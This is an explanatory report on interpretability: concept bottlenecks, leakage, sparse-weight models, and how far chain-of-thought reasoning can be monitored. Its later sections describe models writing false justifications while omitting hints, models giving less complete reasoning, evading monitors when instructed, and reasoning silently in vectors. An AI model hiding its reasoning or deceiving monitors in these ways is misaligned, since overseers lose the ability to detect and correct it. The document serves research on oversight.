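### Concept bottlenecks

A **concept bottleneck model** has two parts. The first turns an input, such as a photograph, into a score for each concept on a human-written list. The second calculates the answer from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this older design for modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They gave one layer one number for each concept and added a penalty for wrong concept scores.

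One of their models graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Suppose a simplified version has only those two concepts, each scored from 0 to 1, and calculates

grade = 1.5 × narrowing + 1.5 × bone spurs

With scores of 0.4 and 0.8, the grade is 1.8. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image can set its score to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.6. The correction works because the second part gets information about the X-ray only through the scores. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using values radiologists had recorded earlier. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3.

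Their other model identified 200 bird species from 112 concepts, such as wing colour. The table compares an ordinary network with three ways of training the two parts.

| Training | Typical error in X-ray grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| separately, the second part on correct concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| one after the other, the second part on the first part's scores | 0.418 | 24.3% |
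| both together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using named concepts did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but this was a favourable case, because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, it reduced accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The concepts helped when Koh and colleagues changed the scenery behind the birds after training. The ordinary network, which had partly relied on the scenery, then misidentified 63 percent of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48 to 50 percent.

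### What a concept score can hide

A score can contain information about something other than the concept it is named for. Suppose two equally common species differ only in their tails, and no concept on the list describes tails. In some photographs the wing is too blurred to see, but 72 percent of the birds in those photographs have red wings, regardless of species. The accurate score for "red wing" is therefore 0.72. But the first part could output 0.71 for one species and 0.73 for the other, and the second part could learn to tell the species apart by whether the score is above 0.72.

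Under the usual −log p rule, this raises the average penalty on the concept score by only about 0.00025, but it can lower the penalty on the species by as much as 0.69, the full penalty for guessing between two equally likely answers. Training both parts together therefore encourages this trick, which researchers call **leakage**. If the second part can distinguish a hundred levels of each score, two scores can carry about 13 bits, more than enough to identify one of 200 species, which takes fewer than 8.

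*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a demonstration in which a model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even with only two concepts active. It attributes leakage to scoring concepts on a graded scale instead of with a plain yes or no. Koh and colleagues saw a related problem on the X-rays when they gave the concept penalty too little weight. Replacing that model's scores with the correct values slightly increased its errors, so the scores no longer measured the concepts they were named after.

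One way to measure leakage is to compare how much a score reveals about the answer with how much the true concept reveals. In the bird example, the true wing colour gives no information about which of the two species the bird is, but the score gives one bit, so one bit has leaked. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed two measures based on information theory, one for leakage about the answer and one for leakage between concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that a leaky score can't be read as the probability that the concept is present.

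The simplest remedy is to round each score to yes or no, so that 0.71 and 0.73 both become "yes". But rounding also erases uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 become the same. Another remedy is to train the second part only on correct yes-or-no labels, so that it doesn't learn to use the decimals. In the bird experiment, this raised the error from 19.9 to 24.0 percent. Removing leakage may explain some of the increase, though joint training could also have improved the concepts in legitimate ways.

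A third remedy replaces the scores with a written caption and separately trains the classifier that reads it. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), adding one suitable concept to the caption raised accuracy on frequently confused flowers from 60.6 to 72.8 percent. This shows that the classifier responds to the words, but the researchers used the right answer to choose which concept to add.

Not everybody considers leakage harmful. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, it is unclear in what sense leakage makes a model less interpretable. One of its test models has 22 numbers for named concepts and 500 for anything else. The paper also argues that partial explanations are still useful, because experts often explain their own reasoning only partially.

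This is a reasonable defence for a bird guide or a medical assistant whose answers people can check. It is weaker for an operator worried about deception, since it would allow the side channels that Wentworth wanted to rule out. Koh and colleagues also use the term "side channel", for a direct path from the input to the answer. They note that such a path could make up for an incomplete list of concepts, but that correcting a concept would then no longer work cleanly, because the path might carry the same concept. Leakage is harder to spot than a direct path because it runs through the named scores.

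### Language models with named concepts

Writing a list of concepts for birds is much easier than writing one for everything people discuss. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a bottleneck in a language model may also discard information that its list of concepts doesn't cover. *Concept Layers* (2025) adds layers of named concepts to an existing model. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) places concepts at several layers but lets the network learn them, so people still have to work out what they mean. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that designers should consider the choice of concepts as basic as the choice of attention mechanism.

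The largest test so far comes from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that writes by filling in blanks. An automated system extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and marked where they occur in over a trillion tokens of training text. The model's final activation h then splits into three parts:

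h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, u is the same kind of sum for roughly 100,000 concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is the remainder. The last step of a language model only multiplies and adds, so each part's contribution to a token's score can be calculated exactly. In the later version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at a time. Picking one of the 33,000 named concepts takes about 15 bits, so the list of named concepts an operator reads is at most about 480 bits long.

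Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 88 percent of the contributions to the output, or 89 percent after the model learned to follow instructions. But they count named and unnamed concepts together. Suppose named concepts add 2.0 to a token's score, unnamed concepts add 1.5, and the remainder adds 0.5. Concepts then account for 88 percent of the score, but named concepts account for only half. If named concepts added 0.5 and unnamed concepts 3.0, the figure would still be 88 percent, but most of the score would come from unnamed concepts.

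The remainder is also a side channel. It contains everything the concepts miss, so the three parts always add up to the original activation. Randomly dropping some of the remainder during training discourages the model from relying on it. Madsen and colleagues considered removing it but kept it because the loss in capability was too large. They also tried to limit leakage by replacing the model's concept scores with the correct labels during part of training, but phased this out before the end because no labels are available when people use the model.

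A more basic limit is that the concepts come after all the ordinary layers. They describe the result of the model's computation, but the computation itself is as hard to read as in any other network. If a model planned something dangerous in the earlier layers, the named concepts might show only what it was about to write. Yudkowsky's principle applies to the system's own thinking, so Steerling satisfies it at best for the last step.

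### Sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the computation at every layer. They trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually kept fewer during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. At that ratio, each number in the workshop program's first layer would have about 60 inputs instead of 60,000.

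The researchers then wrote twenty simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other part of the model fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Removing only that circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

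The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention unit uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Describing the circuit takes 576 bits, with 36 bits to label each part and 16 bits for each connection. The attribution graph in the earlier calculation took nearly half a million bits, though it covered a harder task.

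A second circuit shows that such descriptions can predict mistakes. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average, and the model did fail on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. This is stronger evidence of understanding than a convincing label, because the researchers predicted the error from the description before finding it.

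These weight-sparse models were trained without a list of human concepts. Sparsity limits the number of connections, and the concepts the models learned were recognisable on simple tasks, but there is no guarantee that they will be on harder ones. Even on the simple tasks, some concepts were spread over several parts of the model, and researchers took about a day to explain each of the three circuits they studied by hand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

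Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run, partly because computer chips multiply full blocks of numbers quickly but handle scattered ones badly. The researchers don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translators that converted activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, the ordinary model's output changed too.

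### A world model built separately

Another proposal is to build a readable world model first, apart from any system that acts on it. Operators could then look for the concept "diamond" in a model with no goals and no reason to mislead them. Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher, set out a plan for such symbolic models in a series of posts in September 2025. The plan is meant for worlds where alignment is extremely hard and people get only one attempt. In *Research Agenda*, the opening post, he offered to pay readers who found flaws in the plan.

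Ruthenis thinks he more or less knows how to learn abstractions once somebody has specified the variables they summarise. He also thinks he can handle structures that change from one situation to another. But in *Synthesizing Standalone World Models Part 3 Dataset Assembly*, he admits that he has done little work on assembling the data these methods would use. This is a large gap, because natural abstractions depend on the choice of variables. No working system exists, so nobody can say how much capability would be lost by using one. An agent would also have to make its decisions using the readable model, since an opaque agent could keep a second world model.

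### Does the cost grow with scale?

Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model with and without named concepts, over a thousandfold range of computation, and concluded that the concepts impose a small disadvantage that doesn't grow with scale. For models that write from left to right, their fits imply that ten times as much computation reduces prediction error by about 13 percent without concepts and 15 percent with them. If these trends held indefinitely, the models with concepts would eventually overtake the others. The researchers attribute the difference to a handicap at small sizes, where the concept parts take up about 89 percent of the parameters, compared with only 4 percent in a model with 8 billion parameters.

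That share falls because the list of concepts stays the same length. If a more capable model needed ten times as many named concepts, they would take up roughly 30 percent of a model of Steerling's size. If the list stayed fixed, more of what the model learns would probably have to go into the unnamed concepts and the remainder.

The comparison at full size is also indirect, because it uses other developers' models instead of a version of Steerling without concepts. Before instruction training, Steerling averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, while six models of similar size averaged 57.8 percent. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6 percent on six benchmarks, while five other models averaged 45.4 percent. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the concepts may explain little of either gap.

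When Gao and colleagues widened a sparse model but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became more capable and easier to interpret. However, they have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case requiring one would limit models more as they improved.

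The two projects' results conflict less than their figures suggest, because Steerling adds named concepts at the last step of an ordinary network and lets information bypass them, while sparsity constrains every layer. The penalty probably depends heavily on how much of the computation people can read, so Steerling's small penalty is weak evidence about the penalty for full conceptual legibility. A better test would be to train matched models of several sizes, remove the unnamed concepts and the remainder, and let the list of named concepts grow with the model.

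## Reasoning in words, and how far the words are the reasoning

Commercial language models already do part of their reasoning in ordinary words, although nobody gave them a list of concepts. Before answering, they write a **chain of thought**, a text of intermediate steps that can run to thousands of words, and they read this text as they continue. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this reasoning in words a unique opportunity for AI safety and warned that it might not last. The paper had 41 authors, including researchers from competing companies, universities and a government institute.

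The arrangement resembles Kulveit's modules that exchange readable messages, except that one network sends the messages to itself. Operators can read the messages, but the network's computation between one word and the next is as opaque as before.

### Why long computations pass through the text

A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, passes every token through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move up the stack and across to later tokens but not down, so a result from a late layer can get back to the early layers only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom as input.

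Suppose a model has 60 layers, each layer can carry out one step, and a task has 600 steps that each need the result of the step before. Without writing anything, the model can do at most 60 steps in a row, however much text it has read. If it first writes n tokens, the limit is

longest chain of steps = 60 × (n + 1)

The model therefore has to write at least nine tokens to complete 600 steps. A task with 50 steps fits into a single pass, so the model can answer immediately without writing out any of the steps.

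Some tasks that seem to need many steps in sequence can be done in a few. A person adds 600 numbers one by one, but a network could add them in pairs, keep adding the sums in pairs, and finish after ten rounds. Real models also complete short computations internally, as Claude did when it worked out how many legs a spider has without writing "spider".

The architecture limits only how many steps can run in sequence. Later tokens can draw on the activations of earlier ones, so the text is not a complete bottleneck, unlike the concept scores in an X-ray model. Nine tokens also hold very little information. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each carries at most 16 bits, so nine carry at most 144, enough for about twelve everyday concepts.

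Korbak and colleagues believe that current systems have what they call the externalized reasoning property: on hard enough tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and people can by default understand it. The need for working memory follows from the architecture, but whether people can understand the chain of thought depends on training. Models first learn to predict human text and then tend to use words much as people do. A model could in principle give its words meanings that nobody else knows.

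Models also tend to write out reasoning that they could do silently. Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency less robust than the need to write reasoning out, since changes in training might remove it. They think many of the most severe harms would require long reasoning, but leave open whether all would.

### Readable, faithful and complete

Suppose an assistant model in the workshop has to decide whether to stop the broom. It has a record of twenty trips, a picture of a wet floor and a note from the foreman, who thinks the cauldron is full. It answers "stop". Researchers then repeat the question, changing one piece of evidence at a time. The answer changes if the floor is dry or the note is missing, but not if the number of trips is different.

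A chain of thought is **readable** if people can follow it, **faithful** if the reasons it gives really caused the answer, and **complete** if it includes every important cause. The table applies these definitions to four texts the model might have written.

| Chain of thought | Readable | Faithful | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Twenty trips, so the cauldron is full." | yes | no | no |
| "The floor is wet, so the cauldron is overflowing." | yes | yes | no |
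| "The floor is wet, and the foreman thinks the cauldron is full." | yes | yes | yes |
| the same two reasons in a private shorthand | no | yes | yes |

The first text is the most dangerous because it is a good argument that had no influence on the answer. An operator who read it would expect the broom to keep going if it had made only ten trips.

Readers can judge readability from the text alone. To test faithfulness, researchers can change a stated reason and check whether the answer changes. Completeness is harder to test because someone first has to think of the missing cause. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easy way to track two related properties, legibility and coverage, by having any capable language model grade the text. Such a grader can detect a gap in an argument but would have trouble detecting the foreman's influence if the argument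 looks complete without him.

Laboratories mostly report monitorability, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. One measure multiplies the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. Guan, Wang and colleagues released the code for it in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). A monitor that catches 80 percent of bad cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. The monitor is usually another language model, which might understand text that people can't, so a high score doesn't prove conceptual legibility.

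### What the hint experiments measured

In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic addressed the problem of the unknown cause by giving two models hints about the answers to test questions and looking at the cases in which the hint changed the answer. According to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report by Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and left out the hints.

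Omitting a hint makes a model's written reasoning incomplete but not unfaithful, unless the model also invents a justification. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 75 in every 100 explanations failed the test. If the same were true of that model, at least 38 of those 75 would count as faithful, raising the total from 25 to at least 63, though readers of those 38 would still not learn that there had been a hint.

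Following a hint also takes very little reasoning, so a model can do it without writing about it. The low rates are good evidence that models don't report everything that influences them, but much weaker evidence about long computations. Korbak and colleagues likewise criticized most tests of faithfulness for using simple questions and not separating what a model must write from what it tends to write.

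A checker that sees a model's actions can miss more rule violations when it also reads the model's reasoning. Exame reports a simulation in which the UK's AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, check records of rule violations by another, GPT-6 Astra. The checker missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full chain of thought. Plausible reasoning may have reassured the checker, as Yudkowsky feared explanations would reassure operators. But OpenAI didn't publish the number of records or explain why the checker did worse, and models from one family may share blind spots.

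Other tests, however, suggest that monitoring the chain of thought is useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) states that it can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

### How training changes the text

Developers train reasoning models by **reinforcement learning**, in which a model tries many answers and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a high reward. If the reward depends only on the answer, training does not select the chain of thought for how it looks to readers, which gives them a reason to trust it. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to the model's activations, which training also shapes only through their contribution to the result.

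The same freedom lets the text drift from ordinary language. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each written word subtracts 0.01, because longer reasoning uses more compute. "The third bucket leaks, so only nineteen arrived" has eight words and earns 0.92. "Leak, nineteen" earns 0.98 if it leads to the same answer, so training favours it. Without the length penalty, both earn 1, and only the habits the model learned from human text keep it writing full sentences.

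Korbak and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 and 2022 in which language models trained on outcomes drifted away from legible English. They expect the danger to grow as developers do more of this kind of training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) similarly describes how a shortened text can keep everything the model needs for its task but lose what a reader needs to predict the model's behaviour.

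Drift is not inevitable. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied reports that monitorability rises early in reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. They found that this rise depended strongly on the training data, particularly on how varied they were and whether they included practice in following instructions. Better reasoning alone did not make models more transparent. They traced the gains mainly to more predictable responses and closer attention to the question, rather than to the written reasoning having more influence on the answer. So written reasoning may become more informative to a monitor without becoming more faithful.

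Developers could reward readable reasoning directly, but the model would then be writing its reasoning for an inspector. Korbak and colleagues warn that this might make the text reflect less faithfully how a model reaches its decisions, though they allow that it could also teach models to reason in safer ways. Even without such rewards, training the answer to look good may change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

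OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning. In 2026 it disclosed that automated graders had accidentally seen the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough training pressure on the reasoning would damage monitorability. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that rewards that fail to capture what the developers wanted can also reduce monitorability.

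*Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that further training can substantially restore the monitorability that such pressures remove. The training also made undegraded models easier to predict on three safety benchmarks. These results are encouraging, but once training has shaped the reasoning text for a monitor, the model no longer writes it only for its own use, and researchers would have to show separately that the text still causes the answer.

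### GPT-6 Astra and the findings since

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hid a second meaning in ordinary-looking text. These findings suggest that the chain of thought became less complete, more than that it became less readable.

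The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning does not fully explain the fall.

OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If those flags depend partly on what a model writes about its intentions, some of the improvement could be due to Astra's text being less informative. In most of the tests where Astra escaped notice, it had been instructed to do so, so the results show that it can but not how often it does so unprompted.

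In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) reported a wider study at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They measured how well a model can reason without writing and how well it can control what it writes, two abilities that should make it harder to monitor.

Silent reasoning improved with some architectural changes and with lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model that predicts text better can apparently do more in one pass, so it needs to write out its reasoning for fewer tasks. Control over the text could increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models.

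Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. Inc. Russia, summarizing the study, adds that in some tests the models with more control over their text were no better at avoiding detection. A model's ability to leave something out is therefore weak evidence that it will.

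### Reasoning in vectors

Other designs let a model do more of its reasoning without words. An ordinary model uses its last activation h to pick one token t, and starts the next pass from e(t), the list of numbers that represents that token. In one alternative, it skips the word and starts the next pass from h itself:

words: h → t → e(t) → next pass

vectors: h → next pass

Suppose the model has concluded that the wet floor is probably due to a leak but might be due to an overflow. A single token can name only one of these causes, while a vector can point mostly in the direction for "leak" and partly in the direction for "overflow", so the next pass can work with both. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each also has room for 65,536 bits, compared with 16 for a token, though a network would not use all of it.

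In *The Latent Space*, a survey of this research, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) list the claimed gains of reasoning in vectors instead of words. Most tokens in a written argument serve grammar and coherence, so a model that skips them saves work. It also avoids converting its state into words and back at every step, which takes time and loses fine detail. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that people can't read the vectors directly, because the individual entries don't correspond to anything people would recognise.

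A **looped transformer** uses a related method called recurrent depth, sending the output of a group of layers back into the same group several times before it writes the next token. If the 60-layer model runs 20 of its layers ten times, its longest silent chain grows from 60 steps to 40 + 20 × 10 = 240. It can finish the 600-step task in three passes, writing only two tokens instead of nine. The model still produces a chain of thought, but it may leave out most of the steps that operators could previously have read.

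Kahn's Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (2026) reports that Astra uses recurrent depth in part of its architecture. It cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computation. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to such design changes.

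The November study partly supports him. It found that perplexity and training data also matter, but that some architectural changes improve silent reasoning. Several of the critics Kahn quotes were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

If a model reasoned entirely in vectors, even a very long computation would no longer have to pass through words. To follow the reasoning, operators would then depend on methods that turn activations into sentences, and those methods make errors. Korbak and colleagues suggest studying hybrids that keep some of the reasoning visible.

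Developers can also get more readable reasoning by using more computation. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matches a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor, but the extra computation is expensive for a company that answers millions of requests.
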